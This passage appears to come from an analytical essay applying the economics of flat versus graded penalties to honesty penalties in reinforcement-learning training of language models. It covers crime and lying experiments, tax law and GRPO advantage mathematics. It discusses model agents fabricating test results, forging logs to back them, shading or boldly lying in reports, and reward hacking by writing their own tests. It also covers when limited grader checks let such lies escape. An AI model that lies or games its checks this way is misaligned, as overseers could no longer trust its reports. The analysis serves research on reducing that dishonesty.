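Other economists doubted that the best penalties always rise with harm. In an earlier version of Wilde's article, *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (1989), the general model implies heavier sanctions for more harmful acts only under special assumptions, which Wilde says readers may or may not find reasonable. One necessary condition is that the costs of enforcement against different crimes are joint, so that the same spending helps catch more than one kind of offender.

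Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, agree that the possibility of a worse crime usually lowers the best penalty for the lesser one, but show that it can also raise it. Their abstract gives no example, but robbery and murder may be one. If robberies sometimes end in murder because a victim resists, a heavier penalty for robbery prevents some murders by deterring robberies. When two crimes are substitutes but a person can commit both, they find no necessary relation between the punishments. They also distinguish effective punishment, which takes the chance of being caught into account, from the punishment actually imposed. Even if effective punishment should rise with the severity of the crime, actual punishment has to rise too only if all offenders are equally hard to catch.

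Shavell's result for separate checks has an exception when a second offence covers up the first. *Marginal Deterrence When Offenders Act Sequentially* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014) models a kidnapper who sees what evidence the kidnapping has left and then decides whether to kill the victim. Killing brings no further gain, but it may reduce the expected punishment. A heavier penalty for kidnapping alone therefore gives the kidnapper more reason to kill. As a result, the best penalty for the first offence can be below the maximum even when the authorities can investigate each crime separately.

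In Friehe and Miceli's numerical example, the maximum fine is 10, the first act does 0.5 units of harm and the second does 0.8. The best fines are 6.05 for the first act alone and 10 for both together. If the second act does only 0.2 units of harm, the first fine rises to 9.02, and at 0.1 units both fines are at the maximum. Only about 1% of offenders in the main example go on to the second act, but that possibility lowers the first fine by almost 40%. An agent that has invented a test result faces a similar choice about whether to forge a log file to support it. The theory would favour a lighter penalty for the invented result alone to the extent that the forged log does serious additional harm, for example by misleading everyone who later relies on the records.

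### When checks are limited

In most of these models, the enforcer can carry out as many investigations as the policy requires. Bond and Hagerty assume instead that the number of investigations is fixed in advance, as it is for a tax office that can't hire inspectors at short notice. When more people offend, each of them is less likely to be investigated, so a high crime rate can sustain itself.

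Their model has two people and one investigation, which goes to whichever person looks more suspicious. Suppose two agents write reports and the grader can check only one. As before, shading gains 2 points, the bold lie gains 6 and the maximum penalty is 11. If one agent lies boldly and the other is honest, the grader picks the liar's report 80% of the time, so the expected penalty is 8.8 points, more than the 6 the lie gains. If both lie boldly, each has a 50% chance of being checked and gains an expected half a point. Both agents being honest is therefore a stable outcome, and so is both lying boldly.

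A flat penalty of 11 points leaves the agents in whichever outcome they start from. Suppose the developers reduce the penalty for shading to 4.5 points. An agent that shades while the other lies boldly attracts less suspicion, so the grader checks its report only 30% of the time. Shading is then worth 0.65 points, compared with half a point for the bold lie, so the agent switches to shading. The other agent's bold lie now stands out, and its best choice is to be honest. Once it is honest, the first agent's shading faces a 60% chance of a check and no longer pays off. Both agents end up honest, so the lighter penalty for shading has eliminated the bold lies without leaving any shading.

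Bond and Hagerty show that some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always helps when a group is stuck in the high-crime outcome. When the group is in the low-crime outcome, lowering that penalty can increase crime, and does if the enforcer has little idea whom to investigate. In the example, a shading penalty below 3.33 points would lead honest agents to shade. They also find that more investigations can increase the most serious crime in the low-crime outcome, because the extra capacity may raise the risk more for moderate offenders than for serious ones. Better information about whom to investigate doesn't have this effect.

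A grader with a fixed number of checks for each round of training is in a similar position to the tax office. If the model starts lying more often, the grader is less likely to check each lie. The problem disappears when a program can verify every report using little compute.

### Judges who hesitate to convict

Becker's trade of detection for severity requires that heavier penalties don't make conviction less likely. He noted that judges or juries might be unwilling to convict if punishments were very high. Andreoni (1991) models this in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. Under a standard of reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so uniformly maximal penalties may encourage crime, and the best fines increase with the severity of the offence. For example, if doubling a fine from 4 to 8 reduces the conviction rate from 50% to 20%, the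 expected fine falls from 2 to 1.6.

Experimental judges behave roughly as Andreoni's model predicts. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), participants decided whether to punish a suspected thief after seeing an unreliable signal of guilt. They punished less often when the fine and the uncertainty were high, and they minded punishing the innocent much more than letting the guilty go.

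A program that compares a claimed test score with the real one will mark a false claim as false whatever the penalty. A human grader might be less likely to do so when the penalty is large, and so might a language model grader if its instructions mention the penalty. Developers can avoid this by having the grader decide only whether a statement is false and applying the deduction afterwards. But the developers could still recreate Andreoni's problem themselves. If an honest answer wrongly marked as a lie loses 130 points, they have good reason to require stronger evidence before the grader marks anything as false, and more real lies will then escape detection.

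### The cap and the undeterred

If nothing limits the size of a deduction from a training reward, and the grader catches some share of every kind of lie, the developers can raise a flat penalty until no lie raises the expected reward. Some of the usual objections to maximal penalties are also weaker in training than in law. For instance, Polinsky and Shavell favour lower fines for people who dislike risk because bearing the risk is itself a loss to them, but training rewards don't normally account for such a loss.

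Mistakes by the grader are harder to dismiss. Polinsky and Shavell write the effective deterrent as (1 − εA − εC)pf, where εA is the chance that a detected offender is wrongly acquitted and εC is the chance that an innocent person who is investigated is wrongly convicted. Suppose the developers check half of all reports, and the grader misses 10% of the lies it checks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest reports. Deterring the bold lie that gains 6 points then requires a penalty above 14.1, compared with 12 if the grader made no mistakes. At that penalty, an honest agent loses about 0.35 points per report on average. The loss falls on every honest report that might be checked, so it matters most when the great majority of reports are honest.

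Whether a graded schedule can help depends on the largest expected penalty the developers can impose, which is the detection rate multiplied by the cap. In the two-lie example, a flat penalty is enough if this maximum is above 6 points. If it is below 4, the agent prefers the bold lie even to unpunished shading, so leniency can help only between 4 and 6. The width of this range always equals the gain from shading, because unpunished shading is the best alternative to the bold lie that the developers can offer.

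The gains from lying will vary across an agent's tasks, so some tasks may fall within the range even if most do not. Developers set the rewards themselves, whereas legislators have to guess what a crime is worth to the people who commit it. Developers could therefore keep the flat penalty on every task where it deters the bold lie and use a graded one only where it doesn't. They could also lower the reward for an unverified perfect score, which would reduce the gain from the bold lie and make a flat penalty sufficient on more tasks.

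## How people respond to flat and graded penalties

Marginal deterrence works only if offenders notice that penalties differ and choose the lesser offence because of it. Legislators sometimes raise the penalty for a lesser crime without raising it for a worse one, which lets economists test whether offenders switch to the worse one. The evidence on lies comes from laboratory games played for a few dollars.

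### Raising the penalty for the lesser crime

California's 1994 "three-strikes" law imposed very long sentences on people with a record of serious crime, whichever felony they committed next. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, points out that the law raised the expected penalty for every felony and also flattened the penalty schedule, because the sentence for a repeat offender's minor felony moved closer to the sentence for a violent one.

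If the schedule is flattened by raising the penalty for the nonviolent crime while the penalty for violence stays fixed, her model predicts that fewer people will offend but more will choose the violent crime. The agents similarly switch to the bold lie when the penalty for shading rises from 2 points to 11. Increasing both penalties in proportion can shift the choice either way. If each extra year in prison troubles offenders much less than the year before, the gap between two very long sentences may feel smaller than the gap between two short ones. A proportional increase then works like a flatter schedule.

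Iyengar measured the law's effect using the order in which people had committed their crimes. The law applied only after a conviction for one of a list of "triggering" offences, so someone who had committed a triggering offence and then another felony faced a different sentence for their next crime than someone who had committed the same two crimes in reverse order. She compared how often the two groups reoffended, and how often they did so violently, before and after the law. Subtracting the earlier difference between the groups from the later one removes any difference that stayed constant.

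Participation in crime fell by 20% among offenders eligible for a second strike and by 28% among those eligible for a third. In the third-strike group, the probability that a new crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points. Iyengar attributes this rise to the flatter penalty schedule.

Selection could explain much of the rise in the violent share. Suppose that 100 people in the third-strike group would have reoffended without the law, 20 of them violently. A 28% fall leaves 72. If everyone the law deterred would have committed a non-violent crime, the violent share rises from 20% to almost 28% even if nobody switches to violent crime. The estimated 9-point rise, to 29%, would mean about 21 violent crimes, one more than before. If 30 of the 100 would have been violent, the same rise means about 28 violent crimes, two fewer than before. The number of violent crimes grows only if their original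 share was below about 23%.

Other studies of three-strikes laws disagree about their effect on violent crime. According to Iyengar, Marvell and Moody (2000) compared states and found little effect on overall crime but a significant increase in murders. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) found that the law deterred second-strike offenders, mainly the violent ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if offenders were switching to more violent crimes. The increase in murders is also hard to explain because most states rarely used their laws. By 2000, California had sentenced more than 40,000 people under its law, while no other state had sentenced as many as 1,000. Offenders would have had to fear these rarely used laws a great deal for the laws to raise murder rates across many states.

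Iyengar also found that some repeat offenders moved to neighbouring states with milder laws and committed crimes there. Part of California's fall in crime was therefore displacement, which models with a single enforcer leave out.

Kidnapping in Italy fits the theory more closely because the lesser and greater offences have the same victim. In *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) examined kidnappings between 1960 and 2012, when Italy changed its penalties more than once. Deaths became more common when a higher penalty for kidnapping reduced the additional penalty for killing the victim. In an earlier working paper, *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (2013), they describe the cases as Sardinian and report that the increase in death rates reversed when Italy later raised the penalties for murder.

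The first change is ambiguous in the same way as the California result, since a heavier sentence might drive out the less ruthless kidnappers and leave the more ruthless ones. The reversal is harder to explain by selection, because a heavier penalty for murder gives the less ruthless no reason to return to kidnapping, but gives the remaining kidnappers a reason to let their victims live. Still, the evidence comes from one country and a few legal changes, and policing or the kidnapping trade may have changed at the same time.

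### Sentences across American states

Steep penalty schedules are normal in criminal law. Crinò and colleagues measured how steep the American schedule is with a 2004 survey of 18,185 prison inmates, 8,071 of whom had complete records of their sentence, crime, state and year of arrest. The arrests date from 1953 to 2003. They ranked each crime on the 43 levels of the federal sentencing guidelines, from attempted trespass at the bottom to first-degree murder at the top. The average sentence at the highest level was 30 times the average at the lowest.

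A legislature that cared only about retribution would also punish murder more than trespass, so penalties that rise with the severity of the crime are weak evidence that lawmakers had marginal deterrence in mind. Crinò and colleagues therefore tested two more specific predictions from Mookherjee and Png's model, that a higher maximum penalty allows heavier sentences for lesser crimes and that sentences should be lighter where detection costs more. They used the existence of a death penalty as a proxy for a higher maximum and police wages as a proxy for the cost of detection.

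Both predictions held. Among inmates with similar crimes and backgrounds, sentences were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years for the average inmate. Sentences were also about 8% longer where police wages were one standard deviation lower. Sentencing schedules were steeper in states that had kept the death penalty for longer than average, where the top sentence was 32 times the bottom one, compared with 25 times elsewhere.

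A conservative electorate might favour both executions and long sentences, which would produce the first result even if nobody considered marginal deterrence. To address this, the researchers also compared each state with itself over time, and the association remained. However, few states changed their death penalty laws, so this check relies on a small number of cases. The association was also weaker for economic crimes, where the model should fit best. Inmates convicted of these crimes had sentences about 9% longer in death penalty states, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Crinò and colleagues note that this group leaves out robbers who killed during the robbery, the people whom marginal deterrence had failed to stop. When they measured the maximum penalty by the number of executions instead, the association with longer sentences held for economic crimes too.

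These results all concern lawmakers and judges. The study has less evidence about offenders, though one comparison is suggestive. In the late 1990s, states with high crime rates punished severe crimes less harshly and minor crimes more harshly than other states did. In the early 2000s, these states became harsher on the most severe crimes and more lenient on the least severe, and their crime rates, especially for violent crime, fell faster than elsewhere.

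Marginal deterrence predicts that sequence, but two other things could explain parts of it. States with unusually high crime in one period tend to have larger falls in the next, whatever they do. The sentencing data also include only people who were still in prison in 2004. Someone arrested for a minor crime in 1997 appears only if the sentence was unusually long, while someone arrested in 2003 may appear with a short one. Sentences for minor crimes will therefore seem shorter in the later years even if judges changed nothing.

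### Choosing how much to steal

In an experiment, researchers can set the penalties and see every choice. In *An experimental test of criminal behavior among juveniles and young adults*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2006) let high-school and college students in Eugene, Oregon, steal real money from anonymous classmates. Each student chose from ten menus. Every option combined an amount to steal, a probability of detection and a fine, and students could always take nothing. Thieves who were caught returned the money and paid the fine. Everyone chose as if they were the thief, and a random draw then decided who was the thief, who was the victim and which choice counted.

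The fines were graded. On one menu, with a 75% chance of detection, the fine was 10 cents for stealing 2 dollars, 1.90 dollars for stealing 4, 3.70 for 6 and 5.50 for 8, so each additional dollar stolen added 90 cents to the fine. Stealing 2 dollars yielded an average gain of about 43 cents, while stealing 8 dollars led to an average loss of more than 2 dollars.

Harbaugh and colleagues varied the steepness of these schedules from menu to menu, and the students stole less when additional loot cost more. In the higher-stakes version, high-school students stole an average of $2.91 and college students $4.04. The estimates for that version imply that raising the cost of additional loot by 25 percent, for example from a fine of 80 cents per dollar to a full dollar, cut the average theft by about $1.13. This change also made it harder to combine a large theft with a low chance of detection, so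 the fine was not the only influence.

The students sometimes contradicted themselves, for example by preferring one option to another on one menu and reversing that preference on the next. In the higher-stakes version, the researchers found an average of 1.7 contradictions per student, compared with the 2.6 that random choices would have produced. About half of the students stole something on every menu, and about one in twenty never stole.

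This is fairly direct evidence that how steeply penalties rise with the size of an offence affects how large an offence people choose. However, the sums were small, and Harbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that the participants are not necessarily criminals outside the laboratory. Every menu was graded, so the experiment can't show how much the students would have stolen under a flat fine.

### A flat fine for lying

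In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, Agranov and Buyalskaya (2021) tested a flat fine for lying as one condition in an experiment with 424 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student reported the number on a card, from 1 to 5, and earned 2 dollars for every point reported. Students decided in advance what to report for each of the five cards, and the computer then picked the card that counted. This method shows every lie a person would tell, whereas most lying experiments show only that a group's results were suspiciously good.

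In the baseline condition, 84 students faced no checks. Another 80 faced a 20% chance of an audit, with a $5 fine if the report was false. The instructions made clear that neither the chance of an audit nor the size of the fine depended on the card or the report.

The expected fine is 1 dollar, and even the smallest lie raises the payment by 2 dollars. For cards 1 to 4, falsely reporting a 5 pays 9 dollars on average, while telling the truth pays between 2 and 8 dollars. The best partial lie, a false report of 4, pays only 7 dollars on average, so a full lie is always better. The researchers therefore predicted that anyone who cared only about money would either tell the truth or report a 5, the all-or-nothing choice that a flat penalty produces in theory. Someone indifferent to risk would report a 5 for every card, with or without the fine.

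Without checks, 64% of the students reported a 5 for every card and 23% told the truth for every card. The flat fine did not significantly change how often students lied overall, but it changed which lies they told. They lied significantly less often than in the baseline for card 4, where lying gains the least (2 dollars), but about as often for card 1, where it gains the most (up to 8 dollars).

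Risk aversion is unlikely to be the whole reason. A student holding card 4 can take 8 dollars for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of 10 dollars and a 20% chance of 5. Even a fairly cautious student, whose utility is the logarithm of the payment, would value that gamble at about 8.70 dollars and lie. A modest aversion to lying explains the pattern more easily. If lying feels as bad as losing 1.50 dollars, a student would lie to gain 2 dollars when there is no fine, but not when the expected fine is 1 dollar. The same student would lie to gain 8 dollars in both cases.

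The fine also seems to have made some honest people less honest. The share of students who told the truth for every card was 23% without checks and 3% with the flat fine. The share who reported a 5 for every card also fell, from about two thirds to about a third. The most common behavior under the fine was to overstate some cards without always reporting a 5. Students who did this made up 4% of the baseline group and more than 40% of each group that faced a fine.

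Agranov and Buyalskaya connect the drop in honest students with earlier research in which payments and penalties crowded out people's own motives for behaving well. On this account, a fine can lead people to see lying as something with a price rather than something they don't do, and at an expected price of 1 dollar the larger lies are cheap. Different students took part in each condition, so the experiment can't show that particular honest people began to lie.

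An expected fine above 8 dollars would make every lie in the game unprofitable, so these results apply to flat penalties too low to deter the most profitable lies.

### Fines of uncertain size

Three other groups in the same experiment didn't know the exact size of their fine. One group knew that it would be 3 or 7 dollars with equal chance. Another heard only that it would be at least 3 dollars, and the third heard only that it would be at most 7 dollars. All three groups actually faced the same two fines, which average 5 dollars.

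Announcing only the minimum worked best. Compared with the fixed fine of 5 dollars, it reduced lying by 21 percentage points for card 2 and 31 points for card 3, but made no significant difference for card 1. Even this announcement therefore extended deterrence only from the smallest gains to medium ones, not to the largest.

The expected penalty can't explain the improvement. In a follow-up experiment with 190 new students, those told only the minimum expected to pay an average of 5.30 dollars if caught, while those told only the maximum expected to pay 4.60. With a 20% chance of an audit, the expected penalties differ by just 14 cents. Agranov and Buyalskaya think that dislike of uncertainty contributes, since about half of the students expected their own fine to be higher than the average one. They also suggest that announcing the minimum removes the hope of profiting from a lie even if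 caught. A student with card 3 gains 4 dollars by reporting a 5 but knows that an audit would take back at least 3 of them.

### Why some people tell partial lies

Experiments regularly find partial lies, which would be equally rare with or without a flat fine if people cared only about money. In the standard experiment, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, participants roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers pay more, except for six, which pays nothing.

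Researchers cannot tell who lied, but they can estimate how many people were honest from the share who reported a six. Only an honest person has a reason to report a six, and honest people roll one a sixth of the time, so the estimate is six times that share. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of participants were honest and about 20% lied to the fullest extent. Participants also reported a four, the second-best result, more often than a fair die would produce it, so some people lied but took less than the maximum payoff.

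One explanation is that people feel worse about larger lies and stop where the extra money no longer makes up for it. Another is that they want to hide the lie, since a four looks less suspicious than a five. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found that partial lies become more common when the highest number is less likely to come up, which fits the second explanation because people are more likely to doubt an improbable result.

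The card experiment fits it too. The researchers could see both the card and the report, so a partial lie hid nothing from them. In the baseline, three of the 84 students falsely reported a 4 when they held card 1, six did so with card 2, and three did so with card 3. Agranov and Buyalskaya describe the share of students who told at least one partial lie under the fines as non-negligible but give no percentage, so their results don't show whether the flat fine made partial lies more or less common.

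The two explanations have different consequences for a flat fine. If people stop at a partial lie because larger lies feel worse, a flat fine can make them honest but can't change the size of the lie they prefer, as in Kartik's model. A smaller fine is usually enough to stop them than is needed to stop bold liars. For example, a person with card 1 might feel enough reluctance that the best lie is a report of 3, which is worth 2 dollars more than the truth after subtracting the discomfort. A second person feels no reluctance and gains 8 dollars by reporting a 5. Any expected fine between 2 and 8 dollars makes the first person honest and leaves the second one lying, so the average size of the remaining lies rises only because the person telling the smaller lie has stopped.

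If people tell partial lies as a disguise, whether the disguise helps them depends on how the auditor chooses whom to check. Under random audits, a small lie is no safer than a large one, but an auditor who checks the most suspicious reports gives liars a financial reason to claim less. In the die game, a person might report a four partly to avoid suspicion even though no fine follows, which suggests that some people already act as if suspicion were penalized.

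### What a direct comparison would require

None of these experiments compares a flat fine for lying with one that grows with the size of the lie. The closest are the graded menus of Harbaugh and colleagues, which involve theft, and the card game, in which no fine depends on the lie's size.

Adding a graded fine to the card game as it stands would not be enough. The researchers set the fines so that nobody could lose money, which means no fine can exceed the 10 dollars that a report of 5 earns. With 20% audits, the largest possible expected penalty is 2 dollars. Reporting a 5 instead of a 4 also gains 2 dollars, so even the maximum fine for a 5 and no fine for a 4 would give a student who is indifferent to risk no reason to prefer the smaller lie.

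The comparison becomes possible if the chance of an audit rises to 50%. One group could face a flat fine of 10 dollars, or all their earnings from the report if those were less than 10 dollars. The other could face a fine of 1 dollar for overstating the card by one or two points, 8 dollars for three points and 10 dollars for four. The table shows the most profitable report for someone who is indifferent to risk and not reluctant to lie.

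| Card | Best report under the flat fine | Best report under the graded fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 (the truth) | 5 |
| 4 | 4 (the truth) | 5 |

The flat fine leaves two large lies, which overstate the cards by four and three points. The graded fine leaves four smaller lies, which overstate them by two, two, two and one. The total overstatement is seven points in each case. If the harm of a lie grows with the square of the overstatement, the flat fine leaves 25 units of harm and the graded fine leaves 13. If every lie does the same harm, the flat fine is better because it leaves half as many lies.

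An experiment of this kind would also show how many people follow the predicted pattern. Students who dislike large lies might choose smaller ones under the flat fine too, which would reduce the advantage of grading. The graded fine might also weaken honesty if students took a fine of 1 dollar as permission to exaggerate a little. This is a real possibility because fewer students were honest under the existing flat fine. If the same students reported for every card under both fines, the experimenter could distinguish those who switched to a different lie from those who stopped lying.

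### Tax penalties

Tax law already applies graded penalties to false statements. A tax return is a claim about income, and the penalty for understating income usually grows with the size of the understatement. Economists have long disagreed about which measure of that size should determine the penalty.

In the first standard model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, the penalty is a fixed share of undeclared income. Two years later, Yitzhaki pointed out that many countries base the penalty on the tax evaded instead. This ties the penalty to how much the taxpayer gained from the lie rather than to how far the return departed from the truth.

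For someone indifferent to risk, let t be the tax rate and p the chance of detection. Under Allingham and Sandmo's penalty, a caught evader pays a rate r on each undeclared dollar in place of the ordinary tax. Hiding a dollar is then worth

t − pr

on average. Under Yitzhaki's penalty, a caught evader pays a multiple m of the evaded tax, and hiding a dollar is worth

t(1 − pm)

A higher tax rate makes evasion more attractive in the first expression. In the second, it can't make unprofitable evasion profitable, because the penalty rises in proportion to the gain.

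Suppose a taxpayer hides 10,000 dollars of income and the chance of detection is 40%. At a tax rate of 20%, lying saves the taxpayer 2,000 dollars. A penalty of 60% of the undeclared income and a penalty of three times the evaded tax both come to 6,000 dollars, or an expected 2,400 dollars, so either one deters the lie. If the tax rate doubles to 40%, lying saves 4,000 dollars. The expected penalty on undeclared income stays at 2,400 dollars and no longer deters the lie, while the expected penalty on evaded tax doubles to 4,800 dollars and is still large enough to deter it.

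For taxpayers who dislike risk, the two penalties also lead to different predictions about how the tax rate affects evasion. Under Allingham and Sandmo's penalty, a higher rate increases the gain from each hidden dollar, but it also leaves taxpayers poorer and perhaps less willing to gamble. Evasion can therefore rise or fall. Under Yitzhaki's penalty, only the second effect remains. If people become more cautious as they become poorer, a higher tax rate reduces evasion, a result many economists have found hard to believe.

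The United States bases its main civil tax penalties on the amount of unpaid tax. Under the Internal Revenue Code, the accuracy-related penalty for negligence or a substantial understatement is 20% of the resulting underpayment, and the penalty for fraud is 75% of the part due to fraud. Both are added to the tax itself. The penalty therefore depends on both size and intent. A fraud that saves $10,000 in tax carries a $7,500 penalty, while a careless mistake that saves $50,000 carries a $10,000 penalty. Taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith pay neither penalty. Distinguishing fraud, carelessness and excusable error requires evidence about what the taxpayer knew, and the government has to prove fraud to a higher standard than it would need for an ordinary tax dispute.

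Within each category, the penalty is proportional to the unpaid tax. Someone caught committing fraud pays the tax plus 75% of it, so fraud is unprofitable for a taxpayer indifferent to risk once the chance of detection exceeds 1/1.75, or about 57%. This threshold is the same for fraud of any size, so if every hidden dollar were equally likely to be detected, such a taxpayer would hide all of their income or none of it.

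Detection depends on the kind of income. American employers report wages to the tax authority, which can compare them with the return, while many cash payments leave no such record. At the same 75% rate, the expected penalty is therefore much higher for hiding wages than for hiding cash, and a taxpayer with both has reason to lie only about the cash. This specific enforcement limits the size of the lie without a steeper penalty.

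Taxpayers also have to guess how likely an audit is. Agranov and Buyalskaya describe a tax experiment by Salmon and Shniderman (2019) in which participants responded to changes in a known probability of punishment much as the standard model predicts. When the probability was ambiguous, they hardly responded to changes in it.

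## How reinforcement learning responds to flat and graded honesty penalties

Participants in the card game knew the fine before they chose what to report, and most taxpayers have some idea of the penalty for fraud. But a penalty affects a model in training only by lowering the scores of answers it has already produced. The effect of a flat or graded schedule therefore depends on which answers the model produces and how the algorithm compares their scores.

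### Comparing lies in the same group

GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that answer. In the simplest version, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Suppose that honest reports score 0, shading gains 1 point and a bold lie gains 3. The grader catches half of the lies and deducts 4 points for each, an expected penalty of 2. One group of eight answers contains six honest reports, one caught shading and one caught bold lie. The lies score −3 and −1 and the group average is −0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 for each honest report, −2.5 for shading and −0.5 for the bold lie. With a deduction of 8 points, they become +1.5, −5.5 and −3.5. The heavier penalty pushes the model harder towards honesty, but the bold lie is still 2 points ahead of shading, which is the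 difference between their gains. The flat penalty F cancels out:

A(bold) − A(shading) = (3 − F − r̄) − (1 − F − r̄) = 2

The effect is starker in a group with no honest reports. If the group contains four caught shadings and four caught bold lies, the average score is −2, and the advantage is −1 for shading and +1 for the bold lie. Training then makes the bold lie more probable even though the grader caught every lie, and no flat penalty of any size changes that. Deducting 1 point for shading and 8 for the bold lie reverses the order, giving shading an advantage of +2.5 and the bold lie −2.5.

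If all eight answers are the same lie and the grader catches every one, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty that only takes back what a lie gained can have the same effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, observed this with reward hacking, in which a model passes an automatic check without doing the task. In one of their programming tasks, the model could write its own test and pass it. When a stronger check gave exposed hacks the same score as ordinary failures, hacks still made up 46% of answers at the end of training. When the same check lowered the score by twice as much, hacks fell to 0.04%. With the smaller penalty, a group of only exposed hacks and ordinary failures has equal scores and produces no update, while hacks that escape the check are still reinforced.

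### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely its scores are spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Dividing scores by their spread within a group never changes which of two answers is ahead, so the bold lie still beats shading under a flat penalty. However, the size of the penalty now affects the bold lie's lead. In the group with six honest reports, raising the deduction from 4 points to 8 widens the spread and shrinks that lead from 1.9 to 0.7.

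Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble for graded penalties when lies are rare. If seven honest reports score 0 and one caught lie scores −1, the lie's advantage is about −2.5. It is still about −2.5 if the lie scores −1,000, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of K answers, no advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, find the same problem with penalties for factual errors. When at most one answer in a group attempts the question and the rest abstain, the division turns any penalty the developers chose into an effective penalty of one.

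When a group contains only one lie, that lie has an advantage of about +2.5 if it isn't caught and, under the flat penalty of 4, about −2.5 if it is. With half of all lies caught, the average push on a rare lie is therefore zero, for both shading and the bold lie. Graded deductions of 1 and 8 points make shading more common. A caught shading now scores 0, the same as an honest report, so it produces no push, while an uncaught one still gets +2.5. The average push on the bold lie remains zero despite the heavier penalty. On real tasks honest reports rarely all score the same, so some of the difference between the penalties would remain, but developers who want a graded schedule still have good reason to leave out the division.

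The choice also affects whether heavier penalties can make up for less frequent checks, as Becker proposed. Li and colleagues show that without division, the average update depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability of a check multiplied by the resulting change in reward. With division, a heavier penalty may not make up for fewer checks. In the programming task, where training used division, they checked 10% of the answers that had passed the weak test and gave exposed hacks a score of −2.5, and hacks remained at 40–45% of answers. In a single run with a score of −11.5, hacks fell to 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of training and to 45% when training continued. Checking 20% of the answers at the original penalty brought hacks below 0.3%.

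Even without division, rare heavy penalties make training noisier. On an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues checked a random 28% of passing answers and enlarged the penalty to make up for the answers they didn't check. This suppressed hacking, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with a milder penalty and about as many checks, which targeted groups where few answers had passed.

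### Lies that the model never produces

The algorithm updates the policy only from answers it has sampled. If a model tells a bold lie in 1% of its answers, about one in 13 groups of eight answers contains one. If it tells the lie once in a million answers, a training run with 160 steps, 64 tasks per step and eight answers per task has an 8% chance of including it. If the lie is never sampled, neither its gain nor its penalty enters the updates, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other answers.

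The absence of bold lies in a training run is weak evidence that the penalty deterred them, because the model may never have tried one. In that case, the penalty was never applied to a bold lie, and a new kind of task that makes such lies more likely would bring them out.

### The best policy under a pull towards the starting model

Training usually includes a second penalty, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If π_ref(y) is the starting probability of answer y and R(y) its average reward after honesty penalties, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

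Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets how much that distance costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

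R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The formula is older than language models; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory.

Under this policy, the ratio of bold lies to shadings is their starting ratio multiplied by exp([R(bold) − R(shading)]/β). A flat expected penalty lowers both rewards equally, so it does not change this ratio either. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with 90% honest reports, 9% shading and 1% bold lies, where shading gains 1 point, a bold lie gains 3, and β = 1.

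| Expected penalty for shading and for the bold lie | Honest | Shading | Bold lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| Flat: 2 and 2 | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Graded: 0.5 and 4 | 85.5% | 14.1% | 0.35% |
| Flat: 4 and 4 | 99.1% | 0.49% | 0.41% |

With no penalty or either flat penalty, the model tells about 8 bold lies for every 10 shadings. With the graded schedule, it tells one bold lie for every 40 shadings. Compared with the flat penalty of 2, the graded schedule lowers the rate of bold lies by about 2.5 percentage points and raises the rate of shading by about 10.7 points, so it does less harm only if a bold lie is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as shading.

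That comparison is biased toward the graded schedule, because developers who can impose an expected penalty of 4 on the bold lie can usually impose it on shading too. A flat penalty of 4 produces slightly more bold lies than the graded schedule but far fewer shadings, so the graded schedule is better only if a bold lie is more than 240 times as harmful as shading.

Unlike all the offenders in the earlier sections, this policy doesn't switch to the bold lie when the penalty for shading gets too high. When that penalty rises from 0.5 to 4, the probability of shading falls by 13.6 percentage points, and the other answers gain that amount in proportion to their existing probabilities. Honest reports gain nearly all of it, and bold lies gain less than a tenth of a point.

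The result depends heavily on β. The next table uses the earlier two-lie example, in which shading gains 2 points, the bold lie gains 6, the grader catches half of each, and no penalty can exceed 11. The starting shares are again 90%, 9% and 1%.

| β | Penalties for shading and for the bold lie | Honest | Shading | Bold lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat: 11 and 11 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 1 | Steeper than proportional: 2 and 11 | 77.5% | 21.1% | 1.4% |
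| 0.1 | Flat: 11 and 11 | 37.7% | under 0.01% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | Steeper than proportional: 2 and 11 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.07% |

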